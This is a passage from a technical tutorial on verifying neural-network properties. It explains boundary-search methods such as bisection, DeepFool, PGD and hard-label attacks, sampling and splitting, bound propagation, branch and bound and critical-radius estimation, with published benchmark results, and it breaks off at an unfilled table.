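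The number of inputs affects this count only through L, so the count stays low even for photographs. Bisection also needs only a yes or no from the network at each point. If only one end is known, a random search over a widening range can find the other. For classifiers of tabular data, *Boundary on the Table* (2025) makes larger and larger random changes to an input until the label flips. It then bisects between the last input with the old label and the first with a new one.

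Bisection cannot start when both ends of a line give the same answer. On the line x1 = 0.6, the margin is −0.1 at both (0.6, 0) and (0.6, 1), so the property fails at both ends, but it holds between the crossings at x2 = 0.1 and x2 = 0.9. This happens in trained networks too. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary drew lines between pairs of photographs that their network correctly classified as ships, and 11% of the lines left the "ship" region and re-entered it, so each of those lines has at least two crossings.

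Even when the property is true at one end of the line and false at the other, there may be three or more crossings, and bisection finds only one, which may not be the nearest. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019) therefore note in *Sign-OPT* that bisection gives the distance to the boundary reliably only within a small stretch of the line. Over a longer stretch, a finer search along the line has to come before bisection.

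### Tracing a line exactly

For a ReLU network with known weights, we can find every crossing on a line by going through its linear regions one at a time:

1. Start at one end and record which neurons are on.
2. With this pattern fixed, each neuron's sum and the margin are linear in the position along the line. Compute their values and slopes.
3. Find the first position ahead where some neuron's sum reaches zero. The current region ends there.
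4. Solve g = 0 and keep the solution if it lies inside the region.
5. Switch that neuron on or off and continue from step 2.

On the line x1 = 0.6, this takes three rounds and finds both of the crossings that bisection missed:

| Range of x2 | Neurons on | Formula for g | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | x1 − x2 | x2 − 0.1 | x2 = 0.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | both | 0.3 | none |
| 0.6 to 1 | x1 + x2 − 1 | 0.9 − x2 | x2 = 0.9 |

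Each region takes about as much computation as two runs of the network, one for the values and one for the slopes. Hanin and Rolnick's result suggests that a line meets roughly as many regions as there are neurons, so tracing a line through an ACAS Xu network should take several hundred runs. If the trace finds no crossing, this proves, up to rounding, that there is none on that line, but there may still be crossings elsewhere.

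For networks with smooth activation functions, which have no linear regions to step through, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary use a Lipschitz constant to choose steps small enough that the output is almost linear between neighboring points.

### Following the gradient

The gradient of the margin, written w here, lists how fast g changes with each input. In a ReLU network it consists of the coefficients of the current region's formula. For a change δ that stays in the region,

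g(x + δ) = g(x) + w·δ

We want the shortest δ that makes this zero. Any part of δ perpendicular to w adds length without changing g, so δ must be a multiple of w. Solving for the multiple gives

δ = −g(x) · w / |w|²

which has length |g(x)|/|w|. This is the step in *DeepFool*, a 2016 method by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard. With several rival classes, DeepFool computes one step per rival and takes the shortest.

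If the step ends in the region where it started, it lands exactly on the boundary. Otherwise, a different formula applies at the new point, and the method repeats from there. In the worked example, g is −0.5 and w is (−2, 0) at (1, 0.1), so the first step leads to (0.75, 0.1). That point lies in the bottom triangle, and g there is −0.15 and w is (−1, 1). The second step reaches the boundary at (0.675, 0.175).

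Some researchers estimate the distance to the boundary as |g(x)|/|w|, without looking for the crossing. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tested this on their ship and plane network, the estimates were too small by a factor of about 2 for images very close to the boundary and by a factor of up to 20 or more for others. Searching along the same direction until the label flipped worked much better, finding crossings that were on average only 1.06 times as far away as the closest one they knew of. For 7% of the images, however, the line left the range of valid images before it reached a crossing. Their network has a smooth activation function, so the exact factors need not apply to ReLU networks. The underlying problem still applies, because a linear formula gives little information about what happens far outside its region.

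Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for a violation anywhere in the domain. It repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the margin, then moves the input back into the domain if the step left it. For a box, this means clipping each input number to its allowed range. From (0.6, 0.5), two steps of 0.1 along x1 lead to (0.8, 0.5), where g is −0.1. Bisection between the last two points then gives the crossing.

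PGD cannot move from (0.25, 0.5), because g is constant on the left triangle and its gradient there is zero. DeepFool would have to divide by zero at the same point, though bisection started there without trouble. The usual remedy is to restart from random inputs. The left triangle covers a quarter of the square, and small enough gradient steps reach a violation from anywhere else, so ten random starts all fail with probability 0.25^10, about one in a million.

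A search for a crossing close to a given input should minimize the distance itself. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary compute the closest flip point, where two classes tie for the highest score, by minimizing its distance to the input. For one image, they found a flip point at a distance of 0.178. Minimizing the network's margin within a distance of 0.5 instead led to an image 0.494 away, which made the network look more robust than it was. The two methods took similar computing time.

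Neither method is guaranteed to find the nearest crossing. From (0, 0.5) in the worked example, the crossing at (0.75, 0.5) is 0.75 away, and every small move along the boundary increases the distance. An optimizer that arrives there will stop, although the crossing at (0.5, 0) is only 0.71 away. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary compared several optimization programs and found that they nearly always agreed, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that they found the nearest crossing. The distance to any crossing is still an upper limit on the critical radius.

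### Searching with labels only

Many commercial services return a predicted label but no scores or gradients. Papers on this setting call their methods hard-label or decision-based attacks, because the aim is usually to change a classifier's answer with the smallest change to the input. *GuidedRay* (2026) distinguishes methods that estimate the boundary's local direction, methods that improve a search direction, and methods that use the boundary's geometry. Another approach restricts the search to a finite set of directions.

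HopSkipJump is a well-known example of estimating the local direction. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, start from any misclassified input, for instance the original image mixed with enough noise to change its label. Each round then has three steps:

1. Bisect between the misclassified input and the original to get close to the boundary.
2. Query many random points around this crossing, and average their directions, counting a direction as positive if the point is misclassified and negative if it isn't.
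3. Step along the average, halving the step until the new point is misclassified, and return to step 1.

The average in step 2 approximates the direction of the gradient. In the worked example, four small steps from the crossing (0.75, 0.5) could go in the directions (0.6, 0.8), (0.6, −0.8), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). The first two lead to violations and count as positive, and the other two count as negative. The vertical parts cancel, so the average is (0.6, 0), which points straight across the boundary. With thousands of inputs, the cancellation needs more samples, so HopSkipJump uses 100 in the first round and more in each later one.

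On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the median distance from the original image to the misclassified one was 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. A distance of 0.84, spread evenly over the image's 150,528 numbers, is a change of about 0.002 in each, on a scale from 0 to 1. An older method, Boundary Attack, still had a median distance of 31.95 after 5,000 queries.

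Sign-OPT searches for the direction from the original input in which the boundary is nearest. Measuring the distance to the boundary in one direction by bisection takes tens of queries, but checking whether a new direction has a nearer crossing than the current one takes only one. For example, the crossing at (0.75, 0.6) is 0.269 from the center of the square. Moving the same distance from the center in the direction (1, 0) leads to (0.769, 0.5), where the property fails, so this direction has a nearer crossing.

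Cheng and colleagues used 200 such tests for each gradient estimate. On ImageNet, the average distance was 23.19 after 4,000 queries, 2.99 after 30,000 and 1.21 after 160,000. A standard method with full access to the network's gradients reached 1.51. Labels alone were therefore enough to match it, but this took a very large number of queries.

Both methods now serve mainly as baselines. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares them with newer methods on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the mean distance for one network, Inception-v4, when any wrong label counts as success.

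| Method | Extra help | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | none | 44.53 | 11.65 |
| Sign-OPT | none | 48.23 | 8.79 |
| ARS-OPT | none | 46.60 | 9.30 |
| CGBA-H | smaller search space | 15.12 | 4.10 |
| ARS-OPT-S | smaller search space | 25.02 | 3.92 |
| PARS-OPT | two surrogate networks | 9.91 | 3.05 |

The three ARS-OPT variants are new. ARS-OPT adds momentum to Sign-OPT, so each step also depends on the direction of earlier steps. On this network it was slightly ahead of Sign-OPT after 2,000 queries and slightly behind after 10,000. On a second network, a Swin Transformer, it reached 7.21 after 10,000 queries, against 9.90 for Sign-OPT. The large gains came from the two variants that use extra knowledge. ARS-OPT-S draws its random directions from a space of 9,408 dimensions instead of the full 268,203. PARS-OPT also uses the gradients of surrogates, which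 are other networks trained for the same task. Surrogates did not always help. When the image had to receive one particular wrong label, ARS-OPT-S, which doesn't use them, did best after 20,000 queries.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, set a different task, in which no input number may change by more than 0.05. They report the share of 200 ImageNet images for which each method changed the label of a ResNet-50 network within a given number of queries:

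| Queries | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 3,000 | 23.0% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 100% |

RayS changes every input number by the same amount, up or down, so it only has to choose the signs. It flips the signs in large blocks first, then in smaller ones. ADBA saves queries by comparing two candidate directions with each other instead of bisecting along each. DPAttack keeps this scheme but starts from a direction based on the image's frequency content, and it flips patches that follow that direction's pattern.

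Liu and colleagues' figures for HopSkipJump are hard to reconcile with the original ones. Chen and colleagues reported a median change of 0.017 after 5,000 queries on a 50-layer ResNet, so more than half of their images were well within the limit of 0.05. Liu and colleagues report that only 21% were within the limit after the same number of queries. Different images or settings may explain this, but part of the gap between HopSkipJump and the new methods could come from how Liu and colleagues ran HopSkipJump.

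If a property fails only in a tiny part of the domain, labels alone are little help in finding the first violation, because nearly every query returns "holds" and gives no indication of which direction to search. Finding a first violation is easier for image classifiers, since enough noise changes almost any label.

### Random sampling

Sampling draws inputs at random from the domain and checks the property on each. If a random input violates the property with probability p, then N independent draws include no violation with probability (1 − p)^N. In the worked example, p is 5/16, so ten draws include no violation with probability (11/16)^10, about 2%.

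The same formula gives an upper bound on p when N draws contain no violation. If the violation probability p were 3/N or more, the chance of seeing no violation would be at most e^(−3), just under 5%, because (1 − p)^N is at most e^(−pN). We can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is below 3/N, meaning that the procedure gives a false bound at most 5% of the time, whatever p is. It doesn't mean that p has a 95% chance of being below 3/N, because that chance also depends on how likely different values of p were beforehand.

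Ten thousand samples without a violation put p below 0.0003. Showing that p is below one in a billion takes three billion such samples. The formula doesn't include the number of inputs, but violating sets can become extremely small as that number grows. In the 3-SAT network described earlier, an input can violate the property g > 0.5 only if the distances from its coordinates to the nearest whole numbers add up to at most 0.5. This holds only in a small region at each of the 2^n corners, with volume (1/2)^n/n!, so violations fill at most 1/n! of the domain. For 20 variables this is about 4 × 10^−19, so sampling has no realistic chance of finding a violation.

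### Multilevel splitting for rare violations

Plain sampling throws away the margin and keeps only whether the property held. Webb and colleagues use the margin to reach rare violations in stages, with a method called adaptive multilevel splitting. It works as follows:

1. Draw N random inputs and compute their margins.
2. Set a threshold so that a tenth of the inputs have margins at or below it. If this threshold would be negative, use zero.
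3. Discard the inputs above the threshold and copy the others at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy by a random walk of M steps, rejecting any step that leaves the domain or rises above the threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the moved inputs until the threshold reaches zero.

The estimate of p is the product of the fractions of samples kept at each stage. If the first six thresholds each keep 0.1 of the samples and the seventh keeps 0.3, p is 0.1^6 × 0.3, or 3 × 10^−7. In the worked example, the first threshold is already zero because 31% of random inputs violate the property.

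If there are no violations, the threshold may never reach zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, and report zero. This is safe in that the estimate can only decrease further.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Verifiers had already settled all 500 of its properties, of which 172 fail. Plain sampling with 10^10 inputs per property missed 8 of the 172. Splitting, with N = 10^4 and M = 1,000, missed none, and a typical run took 3 seconds instead of 3 minutes. Each stage takes up to 10^7 runs of the network because of the random walks, and rarer violations take more stages. Splitting therefore saved the most computation, compared with a fixed 10^10 samples, on properties whose violations are not rare. Inputs with more dimensions need longer walks. On a network with about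 two million parameters, only 300 inputs fit in memory at once, but splitting still agreed with plain sampling where both were feasible.

Splitting works well if the margin falls gradually towards the violations. If the violations lie in a narrow pocket among inputs with high margins, the first thresholds may discard every sample near it. Webb and colleagues also caution that a low probability of violation gives little assurance when an adversary chooses the inputs, because the adversary needs only one nearby violation.

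### Property-directed falsification

A related approach shrinks the domain towards promising samples without using gradients. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (Das and Mohalik, 2021) first uses the property to determine which output to increase or decrease. To falsify "COC is at most 1,500", for example, the search maximizes COC. It then draws random inputs, picks one of the best, and narrows the domain along a randomly chosen input coordinate to cut off the worse samples.

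In the paper's example, the domain is 4 ≤ x1 ≤ 6 and 1 ≤ x2 ≤ 5, and the property is that the output stays below 15. Three samples give outputs of 8, 14 and 13. The sample that gives 14 is closest to a violation and has x1 = 6, so the search shrinks the domain towards that side. A new sample at (6, 5) gives 16, which violates the property.

On the ACAS Xu networks, the method drew 150 inputs per round. It found violations in every case that the verifier nnenum reported as failing, including 43 of the 45 networks for property 2. It also found one for property 7, on which Katz and colleagues' verifier had timed out. For property 2 on one network, the method took half a second, compared with 50 seconds for nnenum and 6 for Neurify, another verifier. The published comparison includes only cases where the search succeeded in more than 90 of 100 runs, so it leaves out the harder ones.

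Pushing one output is a rough substitute for lowering the margin. An input violates property 3, for example, only if its COC score is below all four other scores, and a change that lowers COC may lower the others even more. Using the full margin avoids this. Shrinking the box is also irreversible, so an unlucky early round can exclude every violation.

Current tools often combine several of these searches. Among the entrants that Ladner and colleagues describe, SuperSimple runs PGD before attempting a proof, and NNV begins with a fixed number of simulations. SobolBox spreads its first samples evenly over the domain, improves the most extreme ones with two optimizers, and then runs Sign-OPT around the results.

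### What an unsuccessful search establishes

| Search without a crossing | What follows |
|---|---|
| Bisection could not start because the ends agree | nothing about the points between them |
| Exact trace of a line | no crossing on that line |
| DeepFool, PGD or a label-only search | nothing about the domain |
| N random samples, all satisfying | p is below 3/N with 95% confidence |
| Splitting stopped at its minimum | p is probably below the minimum, if the random walks mixed well |

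Only the exact trace gives a proof. SobolBox still reports that a property holds when all the extreme outputs it has found are acceptable. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound, because the true extremes may lie beyond those it found.

A gradient search can stall even when changing one input would produce a violation. In the 3-SAT example, this happens at (0, 1, 0, 0). As the last input rises from 0 to 1, the margin stays at 1 until the input passes 0.5, then falls. PGD therefore has no gradient to follow at (0, 1, 0, 0).

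When a search stalls, its record often shows a gradient at or near zero, or a margin that barely changes from start to finish. A stronger sign is that random sampling finds lower margins than PGD, even though PGD uses more information. We can also test the search by enlarging the domain until it certainly contains violations. For example, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary report a flip point at a distance of 2.14 from one image. A search within 0.5 of that image may well find no violation, but a search within 3 should find one, and if it doesn't, the problem is with the search.

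When the violating set is narrow, few starting points lead to it, even if the gradients are fine. A randomized search may then succeed in only a few of many runs, or splitting may find violations that plain sampling misses, as with the eight collision properties. The lowest margin may also keep falling as the sample grows. None of these signs is certain to appear, and the competition's SoundnessBench contains violations that its designers deliberately hid from PGD. Once we have a violation, bisecting outwards from it in several directions gives an idea of how wide the set is.

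## Proving that a region contains no crossing, and finding the nearest one

To prove that a region contains no crossing, a verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole region. If the bound is positive, the property holds throughout the region, so there is no crossing. The verifier computes the bound from a relaxation, a simpler set that contains every output the network can produce on the region. The relaxation usually also contains outputs the network cannot produce, so the bound can be negative even when the property holds throughout the region.

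The maximum norm measures the distance between two points by the largest difference in any single coordinate. In the worked example, the points of the unit square within 0.3 of (0.25, 0.5) in this norm form a box with x1 from 0 to 0.55 and x2 from 0.2 to 0.8. The lowest margin in the box is 0.15, at the corners (0.55, 0.2) and (0.55, 0.8), so the property holds throughout the box. The following methods try to prove this without listing every linear region.

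### Interval bounds

The cheapest method carries a range of possible values through the network, one layer at a time:

1. The first neuron's sum, x1 − x2, is smallest at 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 and largest at 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.35.
2. The second neuron's sum, x1 + x2 − 1, also ranges from −0.8 to 0.35.
3. ReLU turns both ranges into 0 to 0.35.
4. The margin is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.35 − 0.35 = −0.2 and at most 0.5.

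This range contains zero, so it doesn't show whether the region contains a crossing. The interval bound is loose because it allows both neurons to reach their maximum together, even though the first sum reaches 0.35 only when x2 is 0.2 and the second only when x2 is 0.8. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

For a radius r between 0.125 and 0.5, the same steps give a lower bound of 1 − 4r. Plain intervals therefore prove the property only for radii below 0.25, although it holds for every radius below 0.375.

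### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs, so that opposing effects can cancel. It encloses each ReLU between straight lines. If a neuron's sum s ranges from l (negative) to u (positive), then

α·s ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1. A neuron whose sum cannot change sign on the region needs no enclosure because it is already linear there.

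In the example, l is −0.8 and u is 0.35, so each ReLU is at most 0.304·(s + 0.8). The margin subtracts both ReLUs, so replacing them with their upper lines gives a lower bound:

g ≥ 0.5 − 0.304·(x1 − x2 + 0.8) − 0.304·(x1 + x2 − 0.2) ≈ 0.317 − 0.609·x1

The x2 terms cancel. At x1 = 0.55, the bound is about −0.017, much better than −0.2 but still not a proof. The same calculation gives a proof for radii up to about 0.294.

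An upper bound on the margin can also rule out a crossing, by proving that the property fails everywhere in a region. One example is the strip of the square where x1 is at least 0.8. Upper bounds on g use the lower lines. With α = 0 for both neurons, the bound on g is 0.5, which is too loose to show that the property fails. With α = 1, g is at most 1.5 − 2·x1, which is at most −0.1 on the strip, so the property fails throughout.

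In deeper networks, the widely used CROWN method works backwards from the output. It replaces the last layer of ReLUs with lines, choosing the upper or lower line according to the sign of each weight, and rewrites the result in terms of the layer before. It repeats this until only the inputs remain. Constructing these lines requires l and u for every hidden neuron, which CROWN gets by applying the same procedure to the earlier layers. α-CROWN refines the method by adjusting the slopes of the lines with gradient ascent to tighten the final bound.

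### Branch and bound

Bound propagation is incomplete, meaning that it can fail to give an answer however long it runs. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes the usual remedy, which is to split the problem whenever the bounds are inconclusive:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin for the whole region. If it is positive, stop, because the property holds.
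2. Otherwise, test some inputs in the region. If one violates the property, stop.
3. If neither happens, split the region into parts and add them to a list.
4. Take a part from the list, compute its bound, and discard it if the bound is positive. Otherwise, treat it as in steps 2 and 3.
5. When the list is empty, the property holds everywhere.

General branch and bound finds a function's minimum by narrowing the gap between the lowest value found and the lowest value still possible. Verification needs only the sign of the minimum, so *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) sets the lowest value found to zero at the start, which lets the search discard many parts of the region early.

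One way to split is to choose a neuron and consider separately the inputs for which it is on and those for which it is off. In the example, suppose we first split on the neuron that computes x1 − x2. If it is off, only the other ReLU remains, and that is at most 0.35, so g is at least 0.15. If it is on, the interval bound is still −0.2, so we split on the second neuron as well. This leaves three cases:

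| Case | Formula for g | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron off | 0.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | 0.15 |
| First on, second off | 0.5 − x1 + x2 | 0.15 |
| Both on | 1.5 − 2·x1 | 0.4 |

All three are positive, so the box contains no crossing. The search needed one fewer case than there are activation patterns because the first case covers two patterns. In larger networks, whether the search is feasible depends on reductions like this.

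A verifier can save more work by using each split to tighten the other bounds. When the first neuron is on, x1 is at least x2, so x2 cannot exceed 0.55 and the second neuron's sum cannot exceed 0.1. The interval bound becomes 0.5 − 0.35 − 0.1 = 0.05, so the second split is unnecessary. A method called Clip-and-Verify similarly cuts away parts of the region that cannot contain a violation and tightens the bounds on hidden neurons. Its developers added it to their verifier α,β-CROWN for the 2025 verification competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) write in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the developers reported it could cut both problem size and running time by more than half on networks trained to certify that a control system is stable.

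### Splitting on inputs or on neurons

The other way to split is to cut the input box. In the example, one cut at x2 = 0.5 is enough. In the lower half, the first sum is at most 0.35 and the second at most 0.05, so g is at least 0.1. The upper half gives the same bound with the neurons swapped.

Cutting x1 in half, by contrast, leaves the interval bound at −0.2 in the right half. Further cuts in x1 don't help either, because the piece that contains x1 = 0.55 always has the same bound. It therefore matters a lot which input is cut, and a simple rule is to cut the widest side, which here is x2.

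Input splitting works with any activation function, but it suits networks with few inputs because the number of boxes can grow as fast as the number of points in a grid search. When an output depends slightly on thousands of pixels, halving the range of one pixel hardly changes the bound.

How long neuron splitting takes depends on the number of unstable neurons, whose bounds allow them to be either on or off in the region, and not directly on the number of inputs. Once the splits have fixed all m unstable neurons, one linear program settles the case, so the search ends after at most 2^m cases. Input splitting has no such limit, and it may never finish if the lowest margin is exactly zero.

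Ladner and colleagues report that the verifier PyRAT splits on inputs for smaller networks and problems, and on neurons for larger ReLU networks. A verifier can also combine the two. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines each subproblem as a subset of the inputs together with a list of fixed neurons, so either kind of split can come next. The verifier CORA makes both kinds at the same time.

With hundreds of unstable neurons, the order of the splits matters as much as the choice of input did above. Verifiers usually score each neuron by estimating how much fixing it would tighten the bounds and how strongly it affects the output, then split on the highest-scoring neuron.

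The number of unstable neurons also depends on how a network represents its function. The competition benchmark Relusplitter rewrites networks to have more unstable neurons but the same outputs. This makes the proof harder even though the property boundary doesn't move.

### Finding the critical radius by bisection

A verifier checks one radius at a time to determine whether a property holds everywhere within it. If the property holds within some radius, it also holds within every smaller one, so the result changes only once as the radius grows. Bisection on the radius can therefore locate the critical radius without missing a nearer crossing, whereas bisection along a line can miss one.

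In the worked example, suppose we already know that the property fails within a radius of 0.7 of (0.25, 0.5). Five calls to a complete verifier would go as follows:

| Radius | Answer | Critical radius is between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | holds | 0.35 and 0.7 |
| 0.525 | violation | 0.35 and 0.525 |
| 0.438 | violation | 0.35 and 0.438 |
| 0.394 | violation | 0.35 and 0.394 |
| 0.372 | holds | 0.372 and 0.394 |

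The exact value is 0.375. Narrowing the range to less than 0.001 takes ten calls. A violation is often closer to the starting point than the search radius, and its distance then gives a better upper end of the range.

If a call times out, neither end of the range moves. Suppose the verifier gives up at every radius it tries between 0.35 and 0.438. Then we know only that the critical radius is somewhere in that range. Timeouts tend to occur near the critical radius, because the lowest margin there is close to zero and only a very tight bound can determine its sign. An incomplete verifier has the same problem. With interval bounds alone, the lower end could never rise above 0.25 in this example, however many calls we made.

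In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues use the term "verification gap" for the distance between the largest radius proved safe and the smallest radius with a known violation. They report the smaller of these two radii as the critical radius, which is the cautious choice. To reduce waiting, they run several queries at once and cancel any that become redundant. For example, they can cancel the query at radius 0.2 if they find a violation at 0.1, or the query at 0.1 if they prove that the property holds at 0.2.

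The tests used 12 networks that read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small grayscale images. Each search covered 200 candidate radii, with a limit of one hour per query. Running eight queries at a time instead of one cut the average time per image from 9,781 to 4,433 seconds, but raised total processor time from 10,162 to 27,234 seconds. Running sixteen at a time was slower than running eight, probably because each query had less memory.

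### Minimizing the distance directly

We can also ask a solver for the nearest crossing in a single problem. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron gets a variable a that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. For a neuron with sum s between l and u and output f, the constraints are:

- f ≥ 0 and f ≥ s
- f ≤ u·a
- f ≤ s − l·(1 − a)

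Setting a = 1 forces f to equal s, and setting a = 0 forces f to be zero. To find the critical radius in the maximum norm, we add the condition g ≤ 0, require every input to be within t of its starting value, and minimize t. The worked example has two on/off variables and so four possible settings:

| Neurons on | Smallest t | Where |
|---|---|---|
| neither | no solution | g is always 0.5 |
| x1 − x2 only | 0.375 | (0.625, 0.125) |
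| x1 + x2 − 1 only | 0.375 | (0.625, 0.875) |
| both | 0.5 | x1 = 0.75, with x2 from 0.25 to 0.75 |

The critical radius is therefore 0.375, and two crossings lie at that distance. For Euclidean distance, we minimize (x1 − 0.25)² + (x2 − 0.5)² instead. The two crossings, at (0.625, 0.125) and (0.625, 0.875), are 0.53 away by this measure because both coordinates change. The nearest crossing is (0.75, 0.5), at a distance of 0.5.

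The solver uses branch and bound on the on/off variables, so it doesn't normally have to try every setting. The relaxation is the linear program that allows these variables to take fractional values. If the solver stops early, it still returns the nearest violation it found and a distance below which none can exist. As with bisection, the result is a range, here for the distance to the nearest violation.

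This range can be wide. Bosman and colleagues report that in 2019 Tjeng and colleagues used their mixed-integer verifier and found a considerable gap in every case they examined. In 2023, Strong and colleagues adapted another verifier, Marabou, to minimize the distance directly, and it solved more problems on some benchmarks. Bosman and colleagues chose bisection because it works with any verifier.

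An exact radius is still useful for testing other verifiers, because the correct answer is known in advance. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) computes exact radii by mixed-integer programming, then creates test problems at 0.999 times the radius. Several verifiers wrongly reported violations on these problems.

### How critical radii are distributed

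Most robustness studies fix one radius and report the share of inputs for which the label cannot change within it. Bosman and colleagues instead estimated a critical radius for each of about 100 training images and 100 test images on each of their 12 MNIST networks. A timeout or another failed query widened the gap around the critical radius in only 61 of the 2,301 pairs of image and network.

The results show that a single radius can mislead someone choosing between networks, because the better network can depend on the radius. One network kept its label within a radius of 0.012 for every training image, while another did so for 93% of them. At a radius of 0.04, the first network's share fell to 49% and the second's to 66%.

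For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the radii are log-normally distributed, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. In such a distribution, most radii are fairly small and a few are much larger. If the radii do follow it, a modest sample of images would be enough to estimate how many others have a radius below some limit. However, a test on about 100 images can miss moderate departures from this distribution, especially among the smallest radii, which matter most for safety.

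The distributions of critical radii for training and test images did not differ significantly. An image with a small radius on one network tended to have a small radius on others, but the tendency was weaker for test images (average rank correlation 0.39) than for training images (0.55). A critical radius therefore depends on both the image and the network.

These regularities may not extend far beyond small, conventionally trained networks. The results for most of the networks that Bosman and colleagues trained on deliberately altered images did not fit a log-normal distribution. For larger networks that classify color photographs or traffic signs, so many queries failed that the distributions were unreliable.

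### Reusing conflicts between related queries

Bisection requires a series of nearly identical verification queries, but verifiers normally start each one from scratch. The method in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) saves part of the earlier work. It records a combination of on and off neurons as a conflict whenever branch and bound proves that the combination contains no violation.

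The bisection above shows how this helps. At a radius of 0.438, x1 is at most 0.688, so the margin is at least 0.125 whenever both neurons are on. The property fails elsewhere in that box, but no violation in it, or in any smaller box, has both neurons on. So at the next radius, 0.394, once the search has fixed the first neuron as on, it can fix the second as off without splitting on it.

Conflicts from an old query can be reused in a new one if the new query allows no inputs that the old one excluded and counts no additional outputs as violations. So in a search for the critical radius, conflicts carry over from larger radii to smaller ones, but not the other way. In input splitting, they carry over from a box to its parts. A SAT solver, a program for true-or-false formulas, stores the conflicts and works out what they imply for the current combination of neurons.

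Elsaleh and colleagues added this to Marabou and compared the two versions:

| Task | Average time without reuse | With reuse | Solved without reuse | With reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical radius, 1,000 MNIST images | 315.6 s | 233.5 s | 160 | 185 |
| Input splitting, 491 queries | 84.1 s | 43.9 s | 489 | 491 |

The second task came from training a network to certify that a spacecraft can dock safely. When a query timed out, the method split the widest input range in half and gave each half more time. The test left out 189 easier queries that needed no splitting, because reuse cannot help with those. The average gain over all 680 queries would therefore be smaller.

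On the first task, reuse saved about a quarter of the time, but the search still had not found the critical radius to within 0.001 for more than 800 of the 1,000 images when time ran out. Reuse doesn't make the first query in a series any easier, because it only removes repeated work.

### Finding the verdict boundary in the search tree

Neuron splitting produces a tree whose root is the original problem, and each step down fixes one more neuron. The lower bound on the margin generally rises down a path until, at some depth, it is no longer negative and the verifier can stop. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, call the list of these depths, one for each path, the verdict boundary.

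The verdict boundary consists of the positions in a search tree where the verifier's bounds become good enough, so it is not a property boundary. In the worked example with radius 0.3, interval bounds succeed at depth 1 on the path where the first neuron is off, and at depth 2 on the two paths where it is on. The verdict boundary is therefore (1, 2, 2), even though the box contains no property boundary. With the tighter bounds described earlier, both remaining paths end at depth 1, so the verdict boundary becomes (1, 1) even though the network is the same.

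Ordinary branch and bound computes a bound at every depth until one succeeds. Ren and colleagues skip depths in two ways. Their exponential search doubles the number of fixed neurons (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) until the bound succeeds, then bisects between the last failure and the first success. Their gradient-based search extrapolates from how fast the bound is rising. For example, if the bound is −10 at the root and −6 at depth 4, it has risen by 1 per split and would reach 0 at depth 10, so the search tries that depth next. After finding the right depth on a path, the search still has to handle the opposite choice for each neuron along it, so skipping depths does not skip any cases.

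Skipping relies on the bound rising steadily, but the bound can fall in α,β-CROWN, which readjusts its slopes after every split. Ren and colleagues tested five networks and found that on four of them, the bound never fell along at least 97% of the paths. On the fifth, it never fell along 72% of the paths, though most of the drops were small and local. A drop can slow the search but cannot produce a false proof, because the verifier still needs a valid bound for every case it discards.

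On 500 image-classification problems, the gradient-based search reduced α,β-CROWN's average time by between 17.0% and 29.2%, depending on the network. The exponential search reduced it by about 4%. The gradient-based search saved at most 44.7%, and in the worst case it was 16.7% slower because it overshot the right depth and had to go back. The gains came mainly from long paths. In one problem, paths of 16 to 40 splits needed an average of 6.3 bound computations with the gradient-based search and 11.2 with the exponential search.

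The faster search also proved slightly more properties within the 1,000-second limit, 373 compared with 364. It found 12 violations, and α,β-CROWN found 7. A third tool, Oliva, which directs its search towards violations, found 44 but proved only 284 properties. A separate search for violations is therefore still needed, even when proofs are faster.

### How much current verifiers can solve

The annual verification competition is the broadest comparison of tools. In 2026, its regular track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks, and 13 tools took part. The organizers ran every tool on cloud machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. The networks ranged from ACAS Xu to image classifiers with more than 100 million parameters.

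Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, came first. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. PyRAT solved 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637.

One entrant was deliberately simple. After its PGD search, SuperSimple tries CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, and gives up if they fail. It never splits. It solved 1,551 problems, or 46%, which makes it a useful measure of what branch and bound adds. The table gives proofs first and violations second:

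| Benchmark | Problems | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|
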